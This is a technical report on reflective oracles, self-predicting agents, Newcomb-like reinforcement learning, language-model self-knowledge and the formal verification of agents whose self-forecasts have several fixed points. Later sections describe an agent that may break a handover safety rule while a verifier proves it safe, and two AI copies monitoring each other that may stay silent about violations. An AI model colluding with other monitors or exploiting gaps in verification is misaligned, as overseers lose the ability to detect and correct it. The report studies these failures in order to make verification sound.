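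The program D from the beginning of the report shows why no computable learner can give every computable strategy positive weight in its prior. Suppose a learner plays Matching Pennies and calculates the probability of each of its opponent's moves as an exact fraction. The opponent can be a program that runs the learner and always plays the move the learner rates less likely. The learner gives each of these moves a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first t of them together at most 2⁻ᵗ. If the opponent's strategy had positive weight in the learner's prior, this probability could never fall below that weight, so the weight must be zero.

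Two impossibility results made the problem look worse. John Nachbar's, from 1997 and 2005, covers games like Matching Pennies, where no action is always at least as good as the others and it pays to see the opponent's move first. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, it shows that no class of strategies can have all of these properties:

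- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The class stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every randomised strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one that only ever picks actions to which the randomised strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player has a nearly best reply in the class.

In a 2001 result, Dean Foster and Peyton Young add a small random number, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff. In Matching Pennies, a rational player randomises only when both actions are worth exactly the same. With these payoffs that has probability zero, so the players don't randomise. If they could predict each other, one of them would exploit the other's next move, and that move would have been a mistake.

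### A class that contains its own best replies

A reflective oracle O answers questions about machines that can themselves use O. The class of strategies here contains every strategy that a machine with access to O can follow. If a machine may not halt, its output probabilities can sum to less than 1. O assigns the missing probability, so every machine defines a proper strategy and a program can list all the strategies in the class.

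The class contains a best reply to any of its members. The value of an action is the discounted reward a player can expect after taking it. Distant rewards count for little, so a machine with access to O can approximate this value by looking ahead a limited number of steps. The player then uses the single query described earlier to choose between two actions. Leike and colleagues point out that a deterministic best reply also always exists, but a machine with access to O typically can't compute it.

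The class also needs a member that represents uncertainty about all the others. A strategy ζ dominates a strategy π if there is a number c > 0 such that ζ gives every sequence of actions at least c times the probability π gives it. If c is 1/1000, the total log loss of someone who predicts with ζ is at most about 10 bits higher than that of someone who knows the true strategy is π, however long the game lasts.

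The obvious candidate for ζ is a weighted average of all the strategies, with larger weights for those with shorter programs. But a program can approximate these weights only from below, and they add up to less than 1. The average is therefore not a proper strategy. Predicting the next action from it also requires dividing by the probability of the actions so far, and an underestimate there makes the result too large. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* solves this with a machine Q that consults the oracle about itself:

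1. Q obtains its own code.
2. By binary search with O, it finds the probability ζ(past) that Q, as completed by O, gives to the actions so far.
3. For each possible next action a, it adds up w(π) · π(past, a) / ζ(past) over all strategies π, where w(π) is the weight of π, and outputs a with that probability.

Completing Q can only add probability, so ζ(past, a) is at least ζ(past) times the sum in step 3. The two factors of ζ(past) cancel, so ζ(past, a) is at least w(π) · π(past, a) for every π. Therefore ζ dominates each strategy π with c = w(π). Q avoids an infinite regress because it only queries O about itself and never runs itself.

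Nachbar's result does not apply to the class because the class lacks the third property. Let T₁, T₂, T₃, … be a list of all the machines, and consider the strategy that, in round t, asks O what Tₜ is more likely to do and does the opposite. This strategy is certain to differ from every deterministic strategy in the class in at least one round, so no deterministic strategy in the class takes only actions to which this one gives positive probability.

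The reply to Foster and Young is that a machine with access to O can't represent arbitrary real payoffs, and that O's freedom in completing machines that never halt gives it enough influence over ζ to make two actions worth exactly the same. This limits the solution to the grain of truth problem considerably, because a given oracle can describe only countably many games, and a payoff drawn from a continuous distribution falls outside them with probability 1. The solution needs payoffs that a program can specify and an oracle that balances them exactly.

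### Known games and unknown games

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* proves two convergence theorems, which require different kinds of players.

| | Known repeated game | Unknown game |
|---|---|---|
| The game | The same one-round game again and again, with computable payoffs | Any computable game, which never has to repeat |
| What a player knows at the start | Its own payoffs | Nothing about the rules, and not even that other players exist |
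| What it observes | Everyone's actions | Its own observations and rewards |
| Its beliefs | Each opponent plays ζ | A prior over all environments that a machine with access to O can produce, with computable weights that add up to 1 |
| How it acts | Best reply to its beliefs | Thompson sampling |
| Result, for every ε > 0 | With probability 1, play from some time on is close to that of an equilibrium with error ε | The probability that a player's policy is within ε of the best reply approaches 1 |

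The theorem for known games provides the condition that Kalai and Lehrer's result requires. Leike and colleagues had thought each player must also know the others are Bayesian, but the later paper shows that this is unnecessary. In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up playing heads about half the time, without being told to randomise.

Even with a grain of truth, players who don't know the game can fail to learn their best responses, as an example from Leike and colleagues shows. Two agents play Matching Pennies without knowing it. The first, who wins when the coins match, repeats heads, heads, tails. The second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Each agent's prior gives positive probability to the truth but a very high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from its current habit leads to a reward of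 zero forever, so neither departs from it. Neither ever learns that it could win every round against the other's current play, the first by always playing heads and the second by repeating tails, tails, heads.

Thompson sampling breaks such habits. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment long enough to collect most of the reward that counts, and then draws again. It therefore tests hypotheses that a pure Bayesian would consider too risky.

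The resulting guarantee has a weakness that matters for safety. It compares the agent's policy with the best one available from the current situation onwards. If the agent has broken something it can't repair, even the best available policy is poor, so the agent can still count as optimal. The players also don't learn to predict situations they never reach, so the theorem doesn't determine what they would do there. Like the oracle, the policies are limit computable, and neither theorem bounds how long the players take to converge.

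### Predicting one's own next move

Unlike the players above, Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, doesn't know its own policy. AIXI plans by searching through all future sequences of actions, whereas Self-AIXI evaluates an action by assuming that its later actions will follow a prediction of its own behaviour. This prediction is a weighted mixture of policies, and as *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains, the agent updates the weights according to how well each policy has predicted its actions. Practical systems do something similar when they train a network to imitate the results of an expensive search and then use that network to guide the next search.

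Catt and colleagues argue that Self-AIXI comes to do as well as AIXI, assuming that the agent's actual policy belongs to the class it mixes over. They did not construct such a class, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* provides one, the oracle class. If the mixture is the dominant strategy ζ, a machine with access to O can follow the Self-AIXI policy, so ζ dominates that policy. The agent can therefore learn to predict itself the same way it learns to predict other agents.

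This makes the self-model accurate about what the agent does, but not about what it would do in situations it avoids. Suppose a job takes two consecutive days of work. Each day of work gives a reward of −1, finishing gives 5, and resting gives 0. The agent believes that if it worked today, there would be a 95% chance that it would rest tomorrow. Working today is then worth about −1 + 0.05 × 4 = −0.8, so it rests. It does the same every day, and its prediction that it will rest is always correct. But if it did work for one day, it would see that working a second day is worth −1 + 5 = 4, and it would finish the job. Because it never works the first day, it never gets evidence that its belief about itself is false.

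Catt and colleagues rule out such cases with a technical condition on the agent's behaviour off its usual path. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*, nobody has shown that the condition holds for any combination of policy and environment classes. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes that the agent take a random action with a small probability ε. It proves, without special assumptions, that the agent's policy then comes within a margin of the best one, where the margin is set by ε. In the example, the agent would eventually work for a day by accident and learn that it finishes what it starts.

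### Agents inside their own world model

Self-AIXI has one model of itself and another of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines them. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent's behaviour and its environment. An agent's own actions can then be evidence about other agents, especially similar ones.

Learning to predict itself changes how an agent plays against its own copy. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. If an agent assigns probability q to its opponent making the same choice, its expected payoff is 3q for cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) for defecting, so cooperating is better when q is above 5/7. By contrast, the earlier agents with reflective oracles defect even against an exact copy.

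The paper also shows that agents can notice such similarities without a special assumption. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so a prior that favours short descriptions always links the agent's policy to its environment.

If their beliefs contain a grain of truth, these agents converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent's policy is a best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. They converge to an equilibrium based on the true similarities only under additional conditions. For example, suppose two copies have defected for a long time, and each thinks that if it cooperated, the other would still defect with probability 80%. Cooperating then seems worth 0.6 and defecting 1, so both keep defecting and neither discovers that its copy would have cooperated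 along with it.

### Learning only part of a process

All these results assume that the agent's class contains a complete and true hypothesis, but a developer often knows only part of how a system behaves. Kusum shows that a predictor with a reflective oracle can learn part of a system's behavior even when no hypothesis in its class describes the rest.

In some bit sequences, every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits can be anything. Standard Solomonoff induction, which mixes over all computable hypotheses, can fail to learn this rule. Kusum cites a 2011 construction by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane that uses the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits, which leaves the predictor uncertain about infinitely many even bits. A normalised version of the predictor does learn rules of this kind.

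Kusum represents partial knowledge as a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the next bit is 1. These limits may depend on all the earlier bits. For the even bits the limits are equal, and for the odd bits they are 0 and 1. The predictor's forecasts move into the permitted range with probability 1, whatever process within the limits produces the bits. The proof compares the predictor with a rival that copies its forecasts but moves any forecast outside the range to the nearest limit. Because the predictor belongs to its own class of hypotheses, so does this rival. The predictor therefore dominates the rival and can do only a limited amount worse.

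If the program for the limits is K bits long, the expected sum of the squared distances between forecast and range is at most (K + C) · ln 2 / 2, where C is a constant that depends on the predictor. If K + C is 100, the expected sum is at most about 35, so the expected number of forecasts more than 0.1 outside the range is at most about 3,500. The bound limits the expected number of bad forecasts but not how late they can occur.

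Kusum also constructs an equally good predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in the class, though the forecasts needed for this may be for histories that never occur.

### What ordinary reinforcement learning settles on

None of these learners can run on a real computer. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how standard learning algorithms behave in an environment that reacts to their policy. The agents estimate the value of each action from experience, mostly take the action with the highest estimate, and explore less over time.

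One example is an autonomous car. Suppose a company tests careful and aggressive driving on random days, and other drivers don't know which style the car is using. Careful driving may do better because it causes fewer accidents. But once many such cars are on the road and people know they are careful, drivers cut in front of them, journeys take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

Bell and colleagues prove that if the agent's policy converges, the limit is ratifiable, meaning that it takes only actions that are best given that the agent has this policy. The proof assumes that the agent eventually almost always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. The usual algorithms meet the second condition if their learning rates are suitable, they try every action infinitely often, and the environment responds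 continuously to the policy. A ratifiable policy is a fixed point of the set-valued map that sends each policy to the policies that use only the best actions given that policy. By Kakutani's theorem, at least one exists whenever the environment responds continuously to the policy.

A ratifiable policy can be a bad one, as in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave an open box alone. In Bell and colleagues' version, an agent that takes only the closed box with probability p earns 10p on average when it does so, and 10p + 5 when it takes both. Taking both earns 5 more whatever p is, so p = 0 is the only ratifiable policy, and it earns 5. The policy p = 1 earns 10, but an agent that learns in this way can't settle on it.

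The learner may also fail to converge. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to the city where it expects to find the agent. The only ratifiable policy chooses each city with probability 1/2. An agent that takes its favourite action except for rare random exploration never mixes evenly, so it can't converge. Even if it spends half its days in each city over the long run, Death can predict where it will probably be on any particular day. Its average reward therefore approaches 0, while the even mixture would earn 5. A verifier who looked only at how often the agent chose each city could mistake its behaviour for the ratifiable policy.

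Choosing actions by softmax can help. Softmax agents favor actions that look better, and they favor them more strongly as a temperature parameter falls over time. Bell and colleagues simulated these agents in a version of Death in Damascus whose ratifiable policy goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3, with 20,000 runs or more for each cooling rate. The agents reliably found the policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. But in another problem, with three actions, the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture that repels the learner whenever it gets close, and softmax agents almost surely never converge.

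They also tried rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the agent's probabilities, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −10. In five runs, an agent that explored 1% of the time moved between the three actions in longer and longer cycles. The researchers believe that even the long-run frequencies fail to converge in this game, but they could not prove it.

One possible remedy is to learn the value of whole policies instead of single actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) builds a small agent for Newcomb-like problems. The agent plans for the worst expected reward among the possibilities it considers.

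### How well language models predict themselves

A language model can answer questions about its own behaviour, so researchers can test whether its self-model is accurate. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts. They then trained a second model on the first one's behaviour to make the same predictions. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first model predicted itself more accurately than the second model did, which suggests that it used information the behavioural data did not contain.

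Researchers disagree about that interpretation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models predicted other models better the more similar they were, and had no advantage in predicting themselves beyond what their similarity to themselves would explain. The paper itself concludes that models are better at modelling themselves than others, but that this doesn't show any awareness of their own processing. Other evidence is also mixed. The 2026 survey reports that models' judgments of whether sentences are grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

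*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives stronger evidence for self-knowledge. Researchers fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly selected weights for the options' attributes, so the models could not guess the weights from common sense. In a separate context, the models then reported how heavily they weighted each attribute. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 and 0.50 in two cases, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for models without the training. However, the models may have recalled a fact about the weights stored during fine-tuning rather than observed their own decisions.

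In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested self-prediction on a larger scale, with nine evaluations and twelve model configurations from six labs. To test sycophancy, for example, they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer in each academic subject when the user pushes back. They then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and the measurements. They averaged the results over models and evaluations.

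| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.35 |
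| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models seem to have a theory of how AI systems behave but little specific knowledge of themselves. Frontier models were not significantly better than smaller ones at describing themselves. When a high rate was harmful, the models also estimated their own rate to be 0.15 lower, on average, than that of AI agents in general.

The models behaved differently from one another, especially in discrimination and in following policies during long tasks, so there was something specific to predict and the low correlations are meaningful. Predictions made from the exact questions did contain a small signal specific to the model, since they still had a correlation of 0.12 with its own behaviour after controlling for other models' behaviour. For long tasks the model saw only the starting situation, so some of its errors may come from the difficulty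 of forecasting a long interaction.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models, each on records of its own behaviour, and met what they call a fixed-point problem. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour they were trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so a model's predictions could describe how it behaved before training. Suppose a model gives in to pushback 30% of the time, and training teaches it to report 30%. If the trained model gives in 20% of the time, its report is wrong, and teaching it to report 20% may change the rate again.

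A model trained to report that it gives in at a certain rate may then give in at a different rate. An accurate report would be a fixed point of the map from the reported rate to the actual rate. The residual, the gap between the two rates, is easy to measure after each round of training, but each round starts from a different model, so the map may change between rounds.

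## What an existence proof lets a verifier assume

A developer can measure the gap between what a language model reports about itself and what it does, but a verifier that works from a proof has to assume something about that gap. The convenient assumption is that there is no gap, so the agent does whatever its self-model predicts. A fixed-point theorem establishes only that this assumption could be true, which is not enough to justify it.

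### An assumption that could be true

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose the contrarian agent opens a valve exactly when its predicted probability of doing so is below 1/2. No accurate forecast exists for this agent, so a verifier that assumes one contradicts the rest of its world model. It can then prove both that the agent never opens the valve and that the agent opens it every day, and a proof checker would accept both proofs. Automated provers make this more dangerous because they take any valid route to the goal, and a contradiction among the assumptions may be the shortest.

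A proof of "if the self-model is accurate, the specification holds" would be empty if the accuracy assumption contradicted the world model. An existence theorem rules this out by showing that some forecast stays true after the agent has reacted to it, so the assumption and the world model hold together in at least one case.

An existence proof rules out contradiction only for the principle it covers. Some coherent probability function satisfies the one-way reflection principle, so a verifier can assume that principle without contradiction. Assuming the two-way version, which looks almost the same, would let the verifier prove anything.

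Empty guarantees also occur in rational verification, a field that Michael Wooldridge and colleagues helped to develop. It studies what a system of several agents will do if their strategies form an equilibrium. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020) note in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* that any property trivially holds in every equilibrium if there are no equilibria. Their agents use deterministic strategies, so Matching Pennies has no equilibrium. "The players always match" and "the players never match" therefore both hold in every equilibrium of the game.

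Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, calls this problem the "temptation of chaos". In one example, an agent called the leader makes no choices and always receives 0, and the other agents have no subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning strategies that would remain an equilibrium after any course of events. Because there are no rational responses, the leader counts as receiving more than 1 against every rational response. Brice proposes considering the responses that are as close to rational as possible, which are the strategies from which no agent can ever gain more than ε by deviating, for the smallest ε at which such strategies exist. In the example, that ε is 1, and the check correctly certifies only that the leader receives more than any given negative number.

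### Reflection settles nothing about the outside world

The 2013 theorem gives a reflective probability assignment for any consistent theory T whose language lacks the symbol P. Suppose T combines arithmetic with a description of a chemical plant, and let φ be the sentence "the backup valve closes within one second". If T neither proves nor refutes φ, then T plus φ and T plus ¬φ are both consistent, so the theorem applies to each. It gives one assignment in which φ has probability 1 and another in which φ has probability 0. Both are coherent, assign probability 1 to T, and satisfy the one-way principle.

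A small change to the existence proof gives every value in between. To get a reflective P with P(φ) = 0.7, restrict the proof to assignments that give φ probability 0.7. These still form a non-empty, compact and convex set. The step that needs checking is that the map F still has somewhere to send each assignment:

1. The reflection axioms of an assignment restrict only the new symbol. They are therefore consistent with T plus φ and also with T plus ¬φ, since a model of either theory can interpret the symbol as the axioms require.
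2. Some assignment is thus certain of the axioms and of φ, and another is certain of the axioms and of ¬φ.
3. Mixing the two with weights 0.7 and 0.3 gives an assignment that is certain of the axioms and gives φ probability 0.7.

Kakutani's theorem then applies as before. The resulting system correctly assigns probability 1 to the statement that its probability for φ lies between 0.699 and 0.701. But P(φ) could have had any value, so if an agent opens a relief valve only when P(φ) is below 0.9, reflection doesn't determine what the agent does.

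The argument applies only when φ does not mention P. Reflection does have consequences for sentences about the system's own probabilities. For example, it forces the 0.3 sentence to have probability exactly 0.3. T alone doesn't refute "P('0 = 1') = 1", but no reflective assignment can give that sentence probability 1. So a verifier may use reflection to infer what the system believes about its own beliefs. Any conclusion about whether the backup valve closes in time has to come from T, based on tests of the valve.

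### Three consistent forecasts

Even a question about the agent's own behaviour may have several consistent answers. Suppose an agent can hand a task over to a human or continue alone. Handing over is worth 0.6 to the agent. A support crew receives a forecast p of the probability that the agent will continue, and prepares for solo operation with probability p. Continuing is worth 1 if the crew has prepared and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is p. The safety rule is that the agent may continue with probability at most 0.1.

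The agent hands over if p is below 0.6, continues if p is above 0.6, and is indifferent at 0.6. The consistent forecasts are therefore 0, 0.6 and 1, and the agent obeys the rule only at 0.

A reflective oracle O allows all three. Let action 1 be continuing, and let the agent's program send the query (E, 1/2) to O and take the answer as its action. Following the recipe for choosing an action with one query, E is this machine:

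1. Set u₀ = 0.6, the value of handing over.
2. Run the agent's program once, with fresh randomness, to stand for the crew's decision. Set u₁ = 1 if this run continues and u₁ = 0 if it hands over.
3. Output 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, and otherwise 0.

The probability in step 3 is 0.7 if the crew has prepared for solo operation and 0.2 if it hasn't. Overall, E outputs 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.5p, where p is also the probability that O answers 1.

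| p | Probability that E outputs 1 | Answers that reflectivity allows | Is p consistent? | Does the agent obey the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | Always 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | Always 0 | No | |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | Any mixture | Yes | No |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | Always 1 | No | |
| 1 | 0.7 | Always 1 | Yes | No |

E queries the oracle only about itself, so each of the three consistent values extends to an oracle that is reflective on all queries. This is a special case of the result that an oracle can select any Nash equilibrium of a game. We can therefore prove that some reflective oracle makes the agent obey the rule, and also that another makes it break the rule every time.

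Suppose an engineer solves for the fixed point numerically, starts the search at 0, finds that 0 is consistent, and writes p = 0 into the world model. The verifier then correctly proves that the agent obeys the rule. But if the crew in the real plant expects the agent to continue, it will continue, even though the proof contains no error. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that a world model overapproximate the relevant effects where feasible, and this one leaves out two of the three fixed points.

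The agent's preferences don't help. It expects 0.6 at the first two fixed points and 1 at the third, so picking the fixed point that is best for the agent would mean picking the worst one for safety. The agent wouldn't reconsider, either. Fallenstein and colleagues compare their condition to self-ratification in decision theory, where an action ratifies itself if it is still the best one once the agent accounts for the evidence that it is taking it. If the agent continues for certain, the accurate forecast is 1, and continuing is best. Handing over ratifies itself in the same way.

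The choice can even depend on a programming detail, such as the order in which the search that Leike and colleagues use to approximate a reflective oracle tries candidate values. If (E, 1/2) is the first query on the search's list, trying small values first produces an agent that always hands over, while trying large values first produces one that never does.

### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

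In rational verification, E-Nash is the problem of deciding whether some Nash equilibrium satisfies a given property, and A-Nash is the problem of deciding whether every one does. A verifier might ask either question here. For the property "the agent continues with probability at most 0.1", the answer to E-Nash is yes and the answer to A-Nash is no.

E-Nash is the right question for a designer who can choose all the strategies. Gutierrez and colleagues give the example of two robots on a four-by-four grid with obstacles, each trying to reach the opposite corner. In one layout, no equilibrium gets both robots to their corners without a crash. A second layout has such an equilibrium because both robots have room to wait, and a designer who programs both can install the equilibrium strategies. But each robot's goal is only to reach its corner, so any run in which both arrive is an equilibrium.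 If the model lets the robots carry on after a collision, that includes runs in which they collide on the way. A verifier who doesn't control the strategies therefore needs the answer to A-Nash.

Asking about every equilibrium is also a middle ground between allowing any behaviour from other agents and assuming one particular behaviour. Brice uses the example of a self-driving car. If the specification has to hold whatever other drivers do, including conspiring to kill the passenger, the best strategy is to leave the car in the garage. Assuming one particular behaviour for the other drivers is too trusting. Allowing every rational response lets the car be driven and still covers more than one way the other drivers might behave.

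Checking whether every equilibrium satisfies a property usually takes about as long as checking whether some equilibrium does, because every equilibrium satisfies a property exactly when none violates it. If the agents' goals and the property are formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements such as "eventually" and "always", both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete. The worst-case running time then grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the input size, which is about 4 billion for n = 5 and 18 quintillion for n = 6. In the 2020 algorithm, this growth comes from the length of the agents' goals, and the running time is only polynomial in the number of states of the system. When some equilibrium violates the property, the algorithm also returns the strategies that produce the violation, which an engineer could then examine.

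Simpler goals make the problem much easier. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) considers agents that maximise a long-run average reward, and agents whose goals have the form "if these events keep recurring, then those events keep recurring". For both kinds of agent, the problem is PSPACE-complete for LTL properties, the same complexity class as checking an LTL property of a single system. If both the goals and the property have the "keep recurring" form, the paper shows that E-Nash takes polynomial time for a fixed number of agents. This doesn't carry over directly to A-Nash, because the negation of such a property generally doesn't have the same form.

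Brice shows that, for average rewards, checking whether an agent gets more than a given amount in every Nash equilibrium is coNP-complete. With imperfect information, where agents don't see everything that happens, rational verification can be undecidable.

The meaning of "every equilibrium" also depends on which strategies the method allows. A tool that considers only deterministic strategies would miss the forecast of 0.6 and wrongly certify that the agent does the same thing every night.

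### Whether the agent is at an equilibrium at all

A proof about every equilibrium doesn't apply to an agent that isn't at one. The main result of *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* is that certain learners approach equilibrium, but the paper finds no convincing reason for a player with a private strategy to start at one. For example, if your opponent in rock-paper-scissors has usually chosen rock in similar games, you might well choose paper instead of randomising evenly.

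A verifier can make a weaker assumption than equilibrium, which allows more behaviour. *Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games* (2024) studies verification under the assumption that the players are rational, know that the others are rational, know that the others know this, and so on. In Matching Pennies, the only equilibrium has both players choosing heads half the time. But if the player who wins by matching expects the other to choose heads, that player can rationally choose heads every time, and common knowledge of rationality does not rule that expectation out. A specification that each player chooses heads at most 60% of the time would therefore hold in every equilibrium but fail under common knowledge of rationality.

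Agents can also settle into behaviour that isn't part of any Nash equilibrium. Suppose two copies of an AI system monitor each other, and each can report the other's violations or stay silent. The payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with silence as cooperation. If the copies care only about the current round, both report in the only Nash equilibrium, so a verifier that had checked every equilibrium would approve the arrangement. But the self-predicting agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treat their own choice as evidence about similar agents, so both may stay silent. If they do, they aren't playing a Nash equilibrium, and a proof that covers all Nash equilibria doesn't cover them.

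If the verifier has the agents' strategies, it can check directly whether they form a Nash equilibrium. This is easy with a full payoff table, but most systems are too large to write one out. According to *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025), the check is EXPTIME-complete for systems that involve chance and run for a limited number of steps, with each agent trying to reach a goal state. Subgame-perfect equilibrium is a stronger property but is easier to check in these systems, because a computer can do much of the work in parallel, while the Nash check has steps that must be done in order.

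Knowing the fixed points sometimes reduces the number of nights a verifier has to observe. Suppose the night-time agent has handed over on four nights out of four. This is impossible at p = 1 and has a probability of 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, at p = 0.6. A verifier that did not know which forecasts were consistent would also have to rule out values such as p = 0.1. That would take 29 handovers in a row, which have a probability of just under 5% at p = 0.1. The fixed-point analysis therefore saves 25 nights of testing, but only if the agent is at one of the three fixed points throughout, and an agent that is still learning may not be.

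### What the idealised models are good for

Reflective oracles can still be useful to a verifier even though no physical agent has one, which Fallenstein and colleagues don't dispute. They compare their agents to the perfect Bayesian reasoner, which is equally unrealistic but underlies much of statistics and economics. Their main defence is that studying an agent with unlimited reasoning power inside its own world shows which difficulties of real agents come from being part of the world and which come from limited computation.

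The results so far allow such a sorting:

| Difficulty | What happens with ideal reasoning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| An agent contradicts every prediction of itself | It remains with a halting oracle, and disappears when the oracle may answer at random in borderline cases | Self-reference, together with the demand for a definite answer |
| Several forecasts are consistent | It remains with a reflective oracle | Self-reference |
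| Agents in an infinite chain leave a task to their successors forever | It remains with a reflective oracle | Self-reference, together with the lack of a deadline |
| Nobody knows whether the current guess is final | It disappears for an agent that has the oracle | Limited computation |

In the handover example, even an agent with a perfect oracle doesn't reason its way to the safe fixed point, so a developer can't rely on a more capable model to do so.

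The objection about physical oracles is strong when a verifier wants to apply a theorem about agents with oracles to a real system. No program can even roughly approximate a reflective oracle for all queries, so the verifier would have to bound the difference between the real system and the agents in the theorem. The objection is weaker against the example, where the agent needs the answer to only one query, (E, 1/2), and one stored bit is enough. A device that always answers 1 to that query is reflective on it, and so is a device that always answers 0. It is harder to ensure that the crew and the agent share the device, as in the matching game. If they don't, the agent may continue alone with nobody prepared for it.

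An agent without an oracle is in much the same situation. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* suggests viewing reflective oracles as one model of how agents stop reasoning about each other's reasoning, as anyone with limited time must. Another way to stop is to start from a guess, work out the best action, and use that as the next guess. The night-time agent decides to hand over if it starts from 0.5 and to continue if it starts from 0.7, and in both cases every further round confirms the decision.

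Estimation errors don't change this much. At p = 1 continuing is better by 0.4, so the agent keeps continuing if its estimate of the difference is off by less than that. At the fixed point of 0.6, any error pushes the agent toward one action or the other. So an idealised model can be good evidence of danger even when it is poor evidence of safety. A verifier can show that the rule may fail by finding one consistent forecast under which the agent breaks it, and checking that real errors would not change the agent's choice. To show that the rule holds, the verifier has to deal with every forecast the agent might settle on, and with the possibility that the agent settles on none.

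## Conditions that would make a fixed point a sound abstraction

Engineers who check ordinary software also have to cover every behaviour of a system without listing them all. A program that reads a sensor may run in billions of different ways. The usual solution is to analyse one description that covers all runs, such as "the reading lies between 15 and 30". In 1977 Patrick and Radhia Cousot gave this method a mathematical basis, called abstract interpretation.

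γ(a) is the set of actual values that a description a represents. The description is sound for a set of values if γ(a) contains all of them. A step f# on descriptions is sound for a program step f if f(s) lies in γ(f#(a)) whenever s lies in γ(a). Applying sound steps in sequence preserves soundness, so if the final description contains no unsafe value, no run of the program ends in one.

Many descriptions can be sound for the same values, and *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (2026) singles out the most precise one. A looser description is still sound, but it may include unsafe values that the program never reaches. The overview *Abstract Interpretation* calls the warnings these values cause false alarms. It says no tool can avoid them for all programs while always finishing and catching every error, because the underlying question is undecidable.

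A self-model with a single fixed point p describes the system's behavior as the set {p}, which is sound only if the system always behaves as p predicts. In the handover example, {0} leaves out the other two consistent forecasts. In the turnout example, {8/15} leaves out every turnout that occurs while the pollster is still correcting the forecast.

### Enclosing every fixed point

A verifier can replace the single point with a set, even without knowing where the fixed points are. If p is a fixed point of g and lies in X, then p = g(p), so p also lies in g(X). The verifier can therefore discard the part of X outside g(X) and repeat. For the turnout map g(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p, this gives

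[0, 1] → [0.3, 0.8] → [0.4, 0.65] → [0.475, 0.6].

Each round halves the width, so after ten rounds the interval is narrower than 0.001. If the specification only requires turnout to stay below 0.7, two rounds are enough to prove it. Rounding errors don't make the interval unsound as long as the program always rounds the ends outwards.

These intervals also bound the turnout when the pollster has not reached the fixed point. If the pollster starts with any forecast and then keeps publishing the last turnout as the next forecast, the first turnout lies in [0.3, 0.8], the second in [0.4, 0.65], and so on.

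In the handover example, the interval does not narrow. The agent hands over at forecasts below 0.6 and continues at forecasts above it, so the responses to [0, 1] again fill [0, 1]. No smaller interval can contain every fixed point, because 0 and 1 are both fixed points.

Splitting the interval lets the verifier rule out forecasts that are not fixed points. All forecasts in [0, 0.5] lead to the response 0, so the only fixed point there is 0. Likewise, the only fixed point in [0.7, 1] is 1. Forecasts in [0.5, 0.55] also lead to 0, which lies outside that piece, so it contains no fixed point and the verifier can discard it. Finer cuts leave only 0, 1 and a tiny interval around 0.6. The verifier then checks the safety rule on each remaining piece and correctly finds that the rule can fail.

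Rasheed and Garg (2026), in *Bounding Fixed Points of Non-Monotone Processes*, turn this into a general algorithm for program analysis. In their example, two players claim shares of a resource. The first claims 1 − x² when the second claims x, and the second claims half of what the first claims. The first round of bounds puts the first player's claim between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.5. The next round raises the lower bounds to 0.75 and 0.375. The fixed point is at about 0.828 and 0.414. The algorithm discards a box in which both claims are at most 0.2, because the first player claims at least 0.96 when the second claims at most 0.2.

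Splitting takes a lot of computation when there are many predictions. Cutting each of ten predictions into ten slices gives ten billion boxes. Rasheed and Garg limit the number of pieces by merging nearby ones, which loosens the enclosure but never drops a fixed point.

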